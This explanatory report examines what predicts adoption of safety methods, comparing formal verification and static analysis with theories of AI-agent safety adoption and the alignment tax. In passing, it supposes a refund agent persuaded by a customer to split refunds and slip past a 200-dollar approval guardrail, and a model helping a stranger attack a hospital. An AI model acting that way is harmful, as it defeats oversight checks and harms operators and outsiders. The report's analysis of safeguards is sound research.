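# What predicts whether builders of AI agents adopt safety research methods

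## The methods compared and what counts as adoption

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as code, web pages or databases. For example, a coding agent might read a bug report, edit several files, run the tests and edit again. Because agents take actions, their mistakes can delete data or send money to the wrong person, and researchers have published many safety methods for them. A safety method is a technique that aims to prevent, detect or limit harmful behaviour by an AI system. Builders of agents use only some of these methods. Why they adopt those and not others is an empirical question, and the evidence on agents is still at an early stage.

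Software engineering has decades of evidence on an older version of this question, which is what predicts whether engineers adopt methods for finding faults in programs before the faults do damage. Two families of these methods are static analysis and formal verification. Static analysis automatically inspects program code for likely faults without running it. Formal verification proves mathematically that a design or program meets a written specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. Engineers evidently don't choose between methods on strength of guarantee alone, since static analysis became routine in much of the software industry, while formal verification, which gives a much stronger guarantee, took hold mainly in a few industries where failure is unusually expensive.

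### One small program, two methods

The difference is easiest to see on a few lines of C, a common programming language:

```c
int limits[4] = {10, 20, 50, 100};

int limit_for(int level) {
    if (level > 4)
        return 0;
    return limits[level];
}
```

The function uses a customer's level to look up a spending limit in a table of four numbers. Positions in a C table start at 0, so this one has positions 0 to 3. The programmer meant to reject levels above 3 but wrote 4 instead, so a call with level 4 passes the check and reads whatever is in memory just after the table. A negative level reads memory before it. Programmers call this an out-of-bounds access, and attackers can sometimes use one to extract private data.

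A static analyser works out which values `level` could hold at each line. On entry, `level` could be any integer, and after the check it is at most 4. The table has no position 4 and no negative positions, so the analyser prints a warning at the last line. Nobody had to explain what the function is for, because the rule against going outside a table applies to every program and is built into the tool.

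The warning may still be a false positive, which is a warning about something that is not a real problem. If the rest of the program only ever calls the function with levels 0 to 3, the bad read cannot happen, at least until somebody adds a new call. In *Formal Methods in Industry*, a 2024 survey of industrial practice, ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues attribute such errors to approximation. An analyser raises false alarms when it considers everything the program could do plus some things it could not, and it misses real faults when it considers only part of what the program could do.

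A proof starts from a specification, which here might be that, for every integer `level`, the function reads the table only at positions 0 to 3. The program above does not meet this specification, and any attempted proof fails at level 4. If the engineer changes the check to `if (level < 0 || level > 3)`, the proof has two cases. If `level` is below 0 or above 3, the function returns 0 without reading the table. Otherwise `level` is between 0 and 3, and the table has all of those positions. These two cases cover about four billion possible inputs on an ordinary computer without running the function. The engineer could instead leave the code alone and assume that callers pass only 0 to 3. This makes the proof trivial, but somebody must then show that every caller does so.

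If the third limit should have been 500 and the programmer typed 50, the analyser prints nothing and the proof still succeeds, because neither the built-in rule nor the specification covers the amounts. A fuller specification would list the right limit for each level, but a person would have to write that list correctly. Even then, some things must be taken on trust. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) names the definitions, the model of the machine or language, and the prover that checks the argument. Keles would like people to name the properties they proved instead of talking about "formally verified software".

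Several other methods lie between these two:

- **Type checking** confirms that each value is of the declared kind. It would accept the faulty function, since `level` is an integer as promised.
- **Testing** runs the program on chosen inputs. Tests with levels 0, 1, 2, 3 and 7 would all pass here.
- **Fuzzing** runs the program on masses of unexpected inputs and watches for crashes. Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*, describe how Google's fuzzing service found an out-of-bounds read in FreeType, a font library on over a billion devices, within hours of a change to its code.
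- **Model checking** explores every state that a described system can reach, and returns either a confirmation or a step-by-step route to a violation. It counts as formal verification. Its weakness is that the number of states can outgrow the computer's memory.

Testing and fuzzing can show that a fault exists, but only an exhaustive method can show that a given kind of fault does not.

### Where engineers use formal verification

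Chip design is the industry with the best figures. In a 2022 industry survey, engineers reported formal property checking in 35% of designs and automatic formal checking in 32%, according to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*. Siemens, which owns the survey, explains in *The 2022 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* that the automatic tools extract standard properties from the design, such as freedom from deadlock, and then prove them. Engineers don't have to write a specification, so using these tools is much like using a static analyser. Another SemiWiki article attributes about half of all reported formal use to such ready-made checks. Property checking is also markedly more common on designs above ten million gates. Manufacturers have an obvious motive to check their designs, since they can rarely patch a circuit after shipping it. Ter Beek and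 colleagues cite an estimate that one design error in an Intel chipset cost 700 million dollars.

Certification plays a large part in the use of formal methods in railways and aviation. The European standard for railway software lists them as highly recommended at the two highest safety levels, and engineers developed the control software of Line 14 of the Paris Metro with a formal method called B. Aviation authorities accept formal methods as certification evidence. Huisman, Gurov and Malkis (2020) report in *Formal Methods* that engineers analysed parts of the code of several aircraft, including the Airbus A380, with the tools Astrée and Frama-C. Formal methods and static analysis overlap, since Astrée is a static analyser that considers every possible behaviour and can therefore prove that some errors never occur.

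Use in cloud computing and cryptographic code is more recent. Amazon Web Services runs a tool called Zelkova that translates customers' access rules into logic and checks every request those rules would allow. Ter Beek and colleagues write that by late 2022, Zelkova and the services built on it generated more than a billion solver queries a day. Customers don't have to write any logic. A companion tool shows them who can reach their data, and they mark each finding as intended or not. Amazon has also published a library of cryptographic arithmetic with proofs that the code computes the right results. Outside these industries, the best-known cases are individual pieces of foundational software, such as the operating-system kernel seL4 and the compiler CompCert.

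Elsewhere formal verification has been rare, although nobody has a good overall rate. In *Verification and Formal Methods*, Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues (2009) surveyed 54 industrial projects, mostly in transport (26%), finance (22%) and defence (14%). Because they looked for projects already known to use formal methods, the survey can show where the users were but is little help in estimating how many there were. In 2020 Huisman and colleagues saw many success stories, many of which had each depended on one determined academic, but no systematic integration into daily software development. In 2025 Gu and colleagues judged that the tools were still not mainstream.

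AI is now changing this quickly. In October 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take years of expert effort, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The proofs cover 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled computing environment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Keles concludes that AI has already made formal verification mainstream. That is right about the supply of proofs but probably premature about their adoption, because Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, produced these proofs for libraries that other people maintain. Maintainers adopt verification only when they rerun the proofs and repair them as their code changes. The skills in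 short supply may also be changing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck. Their employer sells that expertise, but the example of the mistyped limit supports their argument.

### Who builds agents, and what they can decide

The two kinds of agent builder are model developers, who train the underlying model, and product developers, who build agents on someone else's model. For example, a shop that makes a refund agent from a commercial model, its own order database and a payment tool is a product developer. Some companies are both.

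Model developers decide what goes into training, which dangerous behaviours to test for before release, and how much of the model's inner workings outsiders may inspect. Product developers choose the model, write its instructions, and decide which tools it may use and when a person must approve an action. They can also add guardrails, which are checks outside the model that block or change an agent's inputs, outputs or actions. For example, a guardrail might hold every refund above 200 dollars until an employee has looked at it. Product developers cannot redo the model's original training, though some suppliers let customers adjust a model with extra examples.

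A fair adoption rate has to leave out builders who could not choose whether to use a method. Perhaps a few dozen builders could adopt a new training method, and a product developer who does not use it has not rejected it. A model developer's decision about the method affects every product built on its model, including products whose makers have never heard of the method.

Both kinds of builder may face an alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safer AI system compared with a less safe one. In the refund example, it includes the customer's wait and the employee's time. Both also face the problem of specification again. The rule "No refund above 200 dollars without approval" is easy to write down and check, but it is hard to write down exactly what "Do not mislead the customer" requires or to check that an agent has followed it.

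### From hearing of a method to relying on it

Adoption here means regular use in real work. Studies often measure something else, and the differences are large enough to change a conclusion.

| | Meaning | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | The builder has heard of the method and knows roughly what it does | Survey questions, with an invented method on the list to catch people who tick everything |
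| Trial | The builder has run it once or in a side project | Survey questions about pilots; logs that show a few runs and then none |
| Regular use | The method runs in ordinary work | Configuration files, build logs, the share of releases it covered |
| Continued use | The team still runs it a year or more later | Repeated observation of the same teams |
| Symbolic adoption | The builder announces or installs the method, and the work goes on as before | A comparison of the claim with its effects: warnings fixed, releases delayed, actions blocked |

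Adoption figures for static analysis, supposedly the routine method, vary with the tools and projects counted. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023) found analysers in 38% of all projects and 70% of mature projects. It cites an earlier study by Beller and colleagues, who found an analyser configured in 60% of popular projects, but usually only one, and not integrated into the workflow. *An Empirical Study on Workflows and Security Policies in Popular GitHub Repositories* (2023) found that only 13.5% of the repositories that could have used CodeQL, GitHub's security analyser, had switched it on. Among the 1,800 C++ developers in JetBrains' *The State of C++ 2025*, 27% reported using the analyser Clang-Tidy, and more than a quarter used no code-quality tool. JetBrains sells such tools and warns that its own customers may have been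 more likely to respond. These figures are compatible because they cover different tools and populations. Static analysis seems to be routine in mature projects, but not in open-source software as a whole.

Installing a tool is also weak evidence of using it. *Dealing with SonarQube Cloud* (2025) examined 321 GitHub projects that had set up a popular analyser and found that 81% were correctly connected to it. The others had misconfigurations or restricted access. Restricting access can be deliberate, so the share with a broken set-up is below 19%. Still, a study that only counted configuration files would have classified all 321 projects as users.

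Surveys can distinguish levels of adoption if they include questions about them. In Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, a 2026 survey of 604 people in chip verification, 82.8% of participants reported using AI beyond evaluations and pilot projects, but only 9.0% called it broadly integrated across their work. Either figure could accurately be reported as the adoption rate, depending on the definition.

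Studies of predictors often report an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of an outcome change when a predictor rises by one unit. If 20 teams in 100 use an analyser, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. With an odds ratio of 2, the odds are 0.5 when the predictor is one unit higher, which is about 33 teams in 100. The outcome could be any row of the table. A free licence, for example, might predict trial very well but hardly predict continued use.

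### Why prevention is hard to sell

All of these methods are preventive innovations, practices whose benefit is that something bad does not happen. The engineer who corrects the check in `limit_for` is certain to lose an afternoon from this month's schedule, and afterwards the program works as it did before. The correction may prevent a break-in, but that break-in might never have happened anyway, and customers may get most of the benefit. Teams learn slowly from experience in these conditions. If a fault causes an incident once in twenty years on average, about nineteen in twenty teams that ignore it will get through any given year without trouble and see no reason to regret ignoring it.

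The business case for formal methods is hard to quantify. Huisman and colleagues say that concrete figures for the costs and benefits are very difficult, if not impossible, to produce, and ter Beek and colleagues knew of only one full cost-benefit analysis, for railways. They also cite a survey of 130 formal-methods experts, who probably favor the methods, in which 15% expected an immediate profit and 58.5% expected one in the medium and long term. A manager working toward a release date may never benefit from a profit that takes that long.

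Some preventive methods leave visible traces. An analyser's warning points to a line of code, where the developer can often see the mistake at once, even if it hasn't caused any harm. A successful proof leaves much less to look at. Safety methods for agents differ in the same way. When a guardrail stops a wrong refund, it leaves a log entry that a product developer can show to a manager. If better training had made the model less likely to attempt the refund, there would be no entry, and the developer could see the benefit only by comparing the model with one trained differently.

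## Theories of adoption and what each predicts

In his 1962 theory, diffusion of innovations, the sociologist Everett Rogers named the visibility of results as one of five attributes that affect how fast an innovation spreads. Later theories come from research on office software, computer security and AI safety. Nearly all of these theories imply that people prefer methods that are useful and easy. They differ on whether usefulness and ease are enough for adoption, and on whose opinion matters.

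### Diffusion of innovations

The definitions in this table follow *The Security & Privacy Acceptance Framework (SPAF)* (Das, Faklaris and colleagues, 2022), a review of why people accept or reject security advice. The last two columns apply the definitions to `limit_for`, the faulty C function that looks up a spending limit.

| Attribute | Meaning | Static analyser | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | How much better the innovation seems than what it replaces | Finds a fault that type checking missed | Rules out the fault for every input |
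| Compatibility | How well it fits people's values, experience and needs | Resembles the compiler warnings that programmers already read | Requires a specification, which many programmers have never written |
| Complexity | How hard it seems to use | Run a command and read the warnings | Write the specification and get a prover to accept the argument |
| Trialability | Whether people can try it on a small scale | Takes an afternoon on an existing project | Possible on one function, after some training |
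| Observability | How visible the results are to others | A list of warnings with line numbers | A message that the proof succeeded |

The analyser's wider use fits the theory, since it looks better on every attribute except perhaps relative advantage. This is weak support, though, because anyone who already knows which method spread can fill in the table to match. The attributes are also perceptions, so if a simple method fails to spread, a defender of the theory can always reply that it must have seemed complex. A fair test has to measure the perceptions separately from adoption, preferably before it.

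*Exploring Perceptions of Colorectal Cancer and Fecal Immunochemical Testing Among African Americans*, a study of cancer screening, repeats the claim that the theory's five attributes explain 49% to 87% of the variance in adoption rates. An adoption rate describes how fast an innovation spreads through a population. The attributes could therefore explain why analysers spread faster than proofs but be little help in predicting which of two companies will buy an analyser.

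Preventive innovations do badly on relative advantage, the attribute Rogers considered most important. *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (Rogers, 2002) attributes their slow spread partly to delayed rewards. His remedy was to rely on recommendations from peers. Das and colleagues found mixed evidence on peer influence. In an experiment with 50,000 Facebook users, people were more likely to explore optional security features if they were shown how many of their friends used such features. But a separate analysis found that people with only a few friends who used the features were less likely to adopt them. One proposed explanation is that early users of security tools look paranoid. If something similar holds among agent builders, publishing adoption figures while they are still low could discourage adoption.

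Rogers also divided adopters by how early they act: innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (13.5%), the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and laggards (16%). The importance of each attribute varies between these groups. People who already use a rare method are mostly enthusiasts, so a survey of them may be a poor guide to what would persuade everyone else.

### Acceptance models

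Fred Davis proposed the Technology Acceptance Model in 1989 to explain why workers accept or reject new information systems. In his model, perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use shape a person's intention to use a system, and that intention leads to use. Usefulness corresponds roughly to Rogers's relative advantage, and ease of use to low complexity. Later versions added the opinions of colleagues, relevance to the job and whether the system produces results people can point to. A 2003 synthesis, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, also includes the infrastructure that supports the user and whether use is voluntary.

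Whether use is voluntary matters a great deal for safety methods. If a company's build system rejects any code that the analyser has not checked, an engineer who thinks the analyser is useless will still run it every day. The model may then apply to the manager who imposed the rule, but a survey of engineers would miss that manager's reasons.

Much of the research on developers also doesn't observe actual use. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a rollout at Microsoft, discusses a recent review of 25 studies of AI-tool adoption in software development. Every empirical study in the review relied on surveys, interviews, focus groups or one-off laboratory tasks. Such studies can show that people who find a tool useful also say they intend to use it, which is a much easier test for an acceptance model than predicting who will be using the tool regularly a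 year later.

Das and colleagues doubted that these general models would work well for security, and knew of no attempt to adapt either of them to predict security behaviour specifically. Security is preventive, it is secondary to whatever the person is trying to do, and its mechanisms are abstract. Their own framework has three conditions:

- Awareness: the person knows about the threat and about a suitable defence.
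- Motivation: the person wants to use the defence, given its costs and what other people will think.
- Ability: the person can put the defence into effect correctly.

All three are necessary, so a shortage of any one limits adoption. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of product developers know about a guardrail, 30% of those want it, and half of those who want it can install it. Then 12% adopt it. If nothing else changes, a publicity campaign that reaches everybody raises adoption only to 15%, while making installation easy enough for everybody raises it to 24%. If nobody wants the guardrail, neither measure has any effect. This pattern fits the review's finding that awareness campaigns often fail to change behaviour.

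Das and colleagues say that nobody has validated the framework empirically. They also designed it for end users, who mostly protect their own accounts, whereas agent builders often protect other people. *Privacy in ERP Systems* (2026) studies people whose work is closer to that of agent builders. It applies a related model, in which behaviour requires motivation, ability and a trigger, to developers and consultants who work on business software. Lack of expertise and conflicts with business needs reduced their ability to protect privacy, and training was one way to improve it. However, the researchers sorted their material into the model's categories, so the study illustrates the model without testing it.

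Rejecting a method may be a sound decision, though the framework and related theories tend to treat it as a problem to overcome. The review cites an argument by the security researcher Cormac Herley that following security advice for a lifetime might take up time worth more than a user's expected loss from an attack. A builder who rejects a safety method may likewise have understood it and concluded that it adds little.

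### Pressure against inconvenience

The acceptance models describe individuals, but in AI safety the adopter is usually a company. The simplest theory of adoption by companies comes from a forum discussion, *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA*. On 6 October 2021, somebody asked Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does applied alignment research, to imagine that it is 2035 and the richest laboratories are not using Redwood's tools, even though the tools make models far safer with almost no loss of performance. Asked what had happened, Shlegeris (2021) answered that laboratories will build aligned models, meaning models that try to do what people want, if the pressure on them to use reliable techniques exceeds the inconvenience.

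He listed the laboratory's leaders, its employees, investors, regulators and customers as sources of pressure. His list of inconveniences is more unusual, because it assumes that the technique performs as well as the alternative:

- It may need different technology. His deliberately silly example is a technique that requires training code in Haskell, a programming language less prone to bugs than Python. Haskell is not much harder to use for machine learning, but all the libraries are in Python.
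- It may need a more complicated process with more moving parts.
- It may need work that the organisation is bad at. Shlegeris had the impression that machine-learning researchers find it annoying to deal with human labellers, and so make too little use of techniques that depend on them.
- It may need a capable and independent red team, which is a group that attacks the system to find its weaknesses, and managers who take the team's concerns seriously.

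From this he derived three ways a laboratory could fail to adopt a technique. In the first, the laboratory just didn't care. That would have surprised him, because he thought nearly all existing laboratories could be persuaded to do fairly easy things. In the second, the laboratory cared somewhat but the technique was too inconvenient, and he thought much of the point of applied research was to prevent this. In the third, the technique was not competitive, and even heavy pressure might not be enough to get it adopted. Two days later he guessed that perhaps 30% of the risk of AI accidents came from cases in which researchers had more or less solved the problem in time but laboratories didn't use the solution.

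Under this theory, a developer adopts a technique when the pressure to do so exceeds the technique's inconvenience, so reducing the inconvenience can have uneven effects. Suppose three model developers face pressures of 2, 5 and 9, measured on the same scale as inconvenience. If a technique has an inconvenience of 6, one of them adopts it. Reducing the inconvenience to 4 leads a second developer to adopt it, but a further reduction to 3 changes nothing. A study of only that last reduction would find no effect, even though inconvenience affects adoption as the theory describes.

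The theory's main weakness is that no such scale exists. A researcher who infers high pressure from a developer's adoption of a technique makes the theory true by definition. To test it, researchers would have to estimate both sides before the developer decides, for example from engineering hours and customers' contract terms. The theory also predicts little about what kind of adoption will follow. A developer under pressure to look safe may find symbolic adoption most convenient.

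Some people in AI safety expect companies to adopt only mitigations that are easy to implement and barely reduce capability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) holds that developers are more likely to implement a technique if it is simple and barely reduces general capability. It recommends its own method, which adds synthetic text to the existing training data, partly for those reasons. The paper offers this as a design principle and did not study developers' choices. Greenblatt (2025) considers a more demanding measure, the safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, he expects technical, logistical and competitive obstacles to prevent companies from making very strong safety cases if powerful AI arrives soon.

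If a company voluntarily kept up a costly safety measure for years, that would be evidence against the view that companies adopt only cheap ones. A public promise to do so would be much weaker evidence, since companies have obvious reasons not to look reckless.

### Paying, reducing or concentrating the alignment tax

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes two ways of dealing with the alignment tax. According to *Alignment tax*, an entry on the web forum LessWrong, companies and governments can be willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it by making safer versions of algorithms less burdensome. In Shlegeris's terms, more pressure makes companies willing to accept the tax, and less inconvenience lowers it. The entry describes a best case in which the tax is zero and a worst case in which alignment would remove all of the system's performance, making it impossible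 to align a useful system.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the tax could be negative, because some alignment techniques also make models more useful. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. According to the essay, the major developers adopted RLHF because they needed it to compete. It also quotes a 2022 finding by Anthropic researchers that alignment training improved large models, while models below about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) lost some capability. If negative taxes are common, developers can be expected to adopt safety methods even if they have no concern for safety.

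One reader of the essay objected that a model trained only to be helpful would probably be more capable still. Others pointed out that the same money might buy more capability elsewhere, and that a dangerous system might remain easier to build than a safe one even if alignment research improves both. The dispute is largely about the baseline. RLHF is well worth the expense when the alternative is a model with no such training, but including harmlessness may well make the model less capable than RLHF for helpfulness alone would. So wide adoption of a technique does not show that developers would accept a loss of capability for the part of it that concerns safety.

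A product developer can also concentrate the tax on the actions that matter most. Let an ordinary action cost 1, and let a fraction f of actions receive treatment that costs k times as much. Then

average cost = (1 − f) × 1 + f × k = 1 + f(k − 1).

If 1% of actions cost ten times as much (f = 0.01, k = 10), the average cost is 1.09 times the original. The developer pays 9% more overall, compared with 900% more if the method applied to every action. Even a hundredfold cost is affordable if it applies to one action in a thousand, because the average is then about 1.10. By this reasoning, an expensive method could spread widely if builders can limit where they use it.

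But somebody must first identify the risky actions. Suppose the refund agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are risky, and an automatic screen catches 90 of the risky ones but also flags 5% of the harmless ones, or 495 actions. If the treatment makes each flagged action cost ten times as much, the average cost per action rises to about 1.53 times the normal cost, compared with 1.09 if only the 100 risky actions were treated. Most of the extra cost comes from false positives, and these figures exclude the cost of the screen. Ten risky actions still get through without the treatment.

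Dangerous actions are easiest to identify when they all go through a single tool. If the agent can move money only by calling the payment tool, the developer knows which calls to check. Identification is harder when the harm is spread over several actions, as when a customer gets around a 200-dollar limit by persuading the agent to make ten refunds of 190 dollars. The formula is also of little use to a model developer considering a new training method, because training can affect everything the model does. And an average hides long delays that affect few actions, such as an hour's wait for approval on 1% of them.

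### Whether only cautious developers adopt

Some advocates of regulation argue that safety research can make matters worse if its use is optional. Cautious developers adopt each new safeguard and slow down, while reckless ones ignore it and pull ahead. Better models attract more investment and help build their successors, so the lead grows, and the least careful companies end up with the most capable systems. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of a race to build human-level AI, in which fear of coming second leads competitors to undervalue waiting. It cites the closure of safety teams at major laboratories as evidence. The closures fit the model, but companies close teams for many reasons.

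The argument assumes that safeguards are slow and that buyers are indifferent to them, and both assumptions can be challenged. A method with a negative tax, or with a tax of a few per cent on well-chosen actions, gives a reckless rival little advantage. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses a supply chain in which companies that build on a model bear costs when it is unsafe. These companies will pay more for a safer model, so the supplier can profit from safety, and competition among these companies generally increases investment in safety.

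This is also a mathematical model, and it shows only that such incentives can exist. It covers harms that cost customers money. A shop loses money when its refund agent gives too much away, so it should be willing to pay for a more reliable model, but it may lose nothing when a model helps a stranger attack a hospital. Market pressure should therefore favour methods that prevent everyday failures, while the argument about cautious developers remains more convincing for rare harms to outsiders.

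### Rival predictions

Most of these theorists did not write about agents, so the table extends their reasoning to agent builders. Nearly all the theories predict that adoption would rise after a price cut, so such a rise would do little to distinguish them. Observing whether better training raises adoption while costs and rules stay the same would be more informative, as would observing which builders respond to an accident.

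| Theory | Cost falls | Training improves | Peers become visible | An accident occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of innovations | Adoption rises, but slowly if the benefit stays invisible | Adoption rises as the method seems less complex | Adoption rises, perhaps only once enough peers use the method | Adoption rises if people now see an advantage in prevention |
| Technology Acceptance Model | Adoption rises if the method also becomes easier or seems more worthwhile | Adoption rises among people who already find the method useful | No effect in the original model; a rise in later versions | Adoption rises only for methods that seem likely to have prevented it |
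| Security and Privacy Acceptance Framework | Adoption rises only among people who are aware and able | Adoption rises only among people who are motivated | Awareness rises; motivation may rise or fall | Adoption rises where people already have the ability to respond |
| Pressure against inconvenience | Adoption jumps at companies near the threshold and stays flat elsewhere | Small effect, unless unfamiliar work was the main obstacle | Adoption rises if customers, employees or investors start to make comparisons | Adoption rises with pressure, starting with the most convenient methods |
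| Only cautious developers adopt | Cautious developers adopt more; others wait until the cost is near zero | Little change among reckless developers | Little change, or rivals use the chance to get ahead | Little lasting change without an enforceable rule |

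## What engineers say keeps them from formal verification

Since the early 1990s, engineers asked about formal methods have repeatedly complained that too few people have the skills, the tools are awkward, the methods fit badly with how teams already work, and it is hard to show that the effort is worthwhile. Most of these engineers were already using formal methods, so they know more about the difficulties of the work than about why other engineers never started.

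Most of the surveys cover formal methods in general, which include formal verification but also writing a precise specification without proving anything about the program. Some researchers also count static analysis.

### Early surveys: skills, tools and missing evidence

In 1993 Austin and Parkin, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, used a questionnaire to find out why industry had been slow to accept formal methods. Woodcock and colleagues, who cite 126 responses, report that the barriers included a lack of demonstrations that the methods were cost-effective and the usual difficulty of changing how people work. Most respondents concentrated on specification.

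The final version of the review by Woodcock and colleagues covers 62 industrial projects, up from 54 in the earlier draft. The researchers sent an open invitation to as many communities as they could and collected the data between November 2007 and December 2008. For 56 of the projects, people who had worked on them filled in questionnaires. The researchers took the other six from the literature. The questions covered techniques, tools, staff, training and results.

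*Industrial Practice in Formal Methods*, a short account of the same data by Bicarregui, Fitzgerald and colleagues, reports that 85% of responses described staff with earlier experience of formal methods. Even so, about a quarter mentioned a lack of robust tools, and one respondent complained that tools "don't lend themselves to use by mere mortals". Others saw a psychological barrier, because many developers like building things and do not want to specify everything first. Three-quarters said they would use similar methods again, yet the researchers knew of very few published reports of a second project. Teams may have carried on without publishing, or they may not have followed through. In the earlier draft, Woodcock and colleagues called their sample "highly biased".

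*Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (Davis, 2013) covers the US aerospace industry. Davis interviewed 31 people at nine organisations, including NASA, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration. The interviewees were 14 experts, nine novices, five users and three managers of users. Davis chose people with a known interest in formal methods or experience of them, and 11 of the 31 worked for her own employer, Rockwell Collins. She asked an open question about barriers and received 120 comments. The largest categories were education, tools and the "industrial environment", which the study's abstract, *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, describes as non-technical problems with staff changes, contracts and schedules.

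Twenty people made 27 comments about education alone. Some wanted more experts, while others wanted managers to learn what formal analysis is. Eighteen of the 31 respondents said their organisation's use of formal methods had increased over the previous five years. This is weak evidence about formal verification in particular, because Davis's definition of formal methods included static analysis, so a respondent whose organisation had only bought a new static analyser could have answered yes.

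### Useful but hard to use

In an online survey of 216 people that ran from August 2017 to March 2019, respondents rated scalability, which is how well a method copes with large systems, as the toughest of seven known obstacles to using formal methods. Skills and education came next. The researchers recruited them through professional forums, mailing lists and personal invitations. Half of the respondents had applied formal methods in practice as engineers or consultants, and only 36 had never applied them in any industry. In nearly every industry, more respondents intended to use formal methods than had already done so.

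The researchers concluded that respondents found formal methods useful but hard to use. They inferred usefulness from the rising intent to use these methods rather than measuring it directly. That inference assumes the Technology Acceptance Model's link between usefulness and intent, so the result can't also count as evidence for the model. People with more experience of a technique were also more likely to plan to use it again. Experience may have persuaded them, or those who disliked the technique may have stopped early and so gained little experience. With an estimated response rate of 1 to 2%, the survey probably missed most people who had no interest in the subject.

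*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) invited 170 prominent specialists, starting with the chairs and invited speakers of a conference series on industrial formal methods. Of these, 130 answered, including three Turing Award winners. When asked what limits adoption by industry, each expert could choose up to 12 answers from a list. Most chose engineers' lack of proper training (71.5%) and developers' reluctance to change their way of working (62.3%). Only 26.9% said that the methods are too costly with no perceived immediate added value, 13.1% that other approaches to quality work better, and 7.7% that formal methods focus on the wrong problems.

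The experts may be right, but people who have spent their careers on formal methods are perhaps the least likely to choose an answer that makes those methods look like a poor investment. A manager who had compared formal methods with another month of testing might rank the answers differently.

### What users report in detail

Deductive verification, a kind of formal verification, proves that a program's code meets its specification, either automatically or with a person building the proof step by step. For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) approached 56 people through professional contacts and referrals, interviewed 30 of them for about an hour each, and analysed 29 of the interviews. Participants described one success and one failure, then discussed which parts of verification took longest and what prevented its wider use. Most worked in universities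 or the public sector, although 27 of the interviews dealt with industrial projects. Seventeen participants helped develop tools that they used.

Nineteen of the 29 said the work demands a lot of expertise, and 16 raised the speed of automatic tools, mostly as a concern. Ten wanted more automation or found its absence a problem, but nine described automatic tools as black boxes. When a proof fails, the user often cannot tell whether the program is wrong, the tool is at fault, or the solver inside it has run into difficulty, so the automation that saves effort can also leave the user stuck. Five wanted finer control over the process.

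Questions on programming forums are a useful check on the interviews because researchers don't choose who posts them. *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?* (Oliveira, Mendes and Carreira, 2025) analysed 1,420 Stack Overflow questions about languages and tools with built-in support for verification, mostly Dafny and Frama-C, and surveyed 31 practitioners. Steep learning curves and poor usability came up again. However, people who post questions about a tool have usually started using it, so the forum questions reveal little about why other engineers never try.

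Users of Dezyne, a commercial tool from the Dutch company Verum, were more satisfied. A programmer describes components and the messages they exchange in a language that resembles ordinary code. Dezyne then uses model checking to look for faults such as deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever, and generates C or C++. Chiari, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry*, interviewed seven practitioners from companies that use it. The practitioners said that Dezyne changed their design work substantially but the rest of development only slightly, and that they spent less effort finding defects. All seven found its language difficult, especially to learn. Four said that it scaled well, and one of them said he could always split a model into parts that Dezyne could check within minutes.

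Verum's management suggested the interviewees, and one of the researchers works there. The researchers also required at least six months' experience, which excluded anyone who had given up sooner. The interviews are therefore more informative about people who stay with a method than about those who give up. Five of the seven interviewees thought it possible to assess the quality of a complex system without formal methods, compared with 42% of Garavel and colleagues' experts. It seems engineers can use a formal method at work without thinking it essential.

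### Engineers without formal training

*Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (Li, Lam and colleagues, 2026) is a rare account of engineers who had not chosen formal methods, in this case at the defence company BAE Systems. Li, Lam and colleagues, who work in the company's research branch, looked for tools that a team of experienced C++ programmers would accept. The team made clear that it had little interest in any tool with a new specification or annotation language. Annotations are notes in the code that specify what a prover should assume and check.

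The researchers tried annotations anyway. To verify a five-line loop that adds the numbers from 0 to 9, they had to write seven lines of annotation, partly to show that the loop ends, which even a novice programmer can see. The team also had documented requirements only for the system as a whole, so someone would have had to work out what each function was supposed to do. The engineers were mainly interested in static analysis that needed no manual effort, but the analysers the researchers ran produced more than 160,000 detections.

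This is one team's opinion, reported by researchers who did not run a formal user study, but it suggests that engineers can reject formal verification before the prover's quality matters. The team would adopt new tools only if they clearly saved time and money.

### Which barriers recur, and among whom

| Source | Skills | Tools | Fit with existing work | Cost and benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin and Parkin | Notation and mathematics hard to understand | Too few suitable tools | Resistance to changes of process | No demonstrations of cost-effectiveness |
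| Woodcock and colleagues | Lack of skills a major obstacle | Too few robust tools, in about a quarter of responses | A wish for checks inside existing tools | No cost data from about half the projects |
| Davis | 27 of 120 comments | Among the top three categories | Among the top three categories | 7 comments that decision makers see no advantage over testing |
| Garavel and colleagues | 71.5% ticked lack of training | 66.9% ticked limited academic tools | 66.9% ticked poor integration | 26.9% ticked high cost without immediate value |
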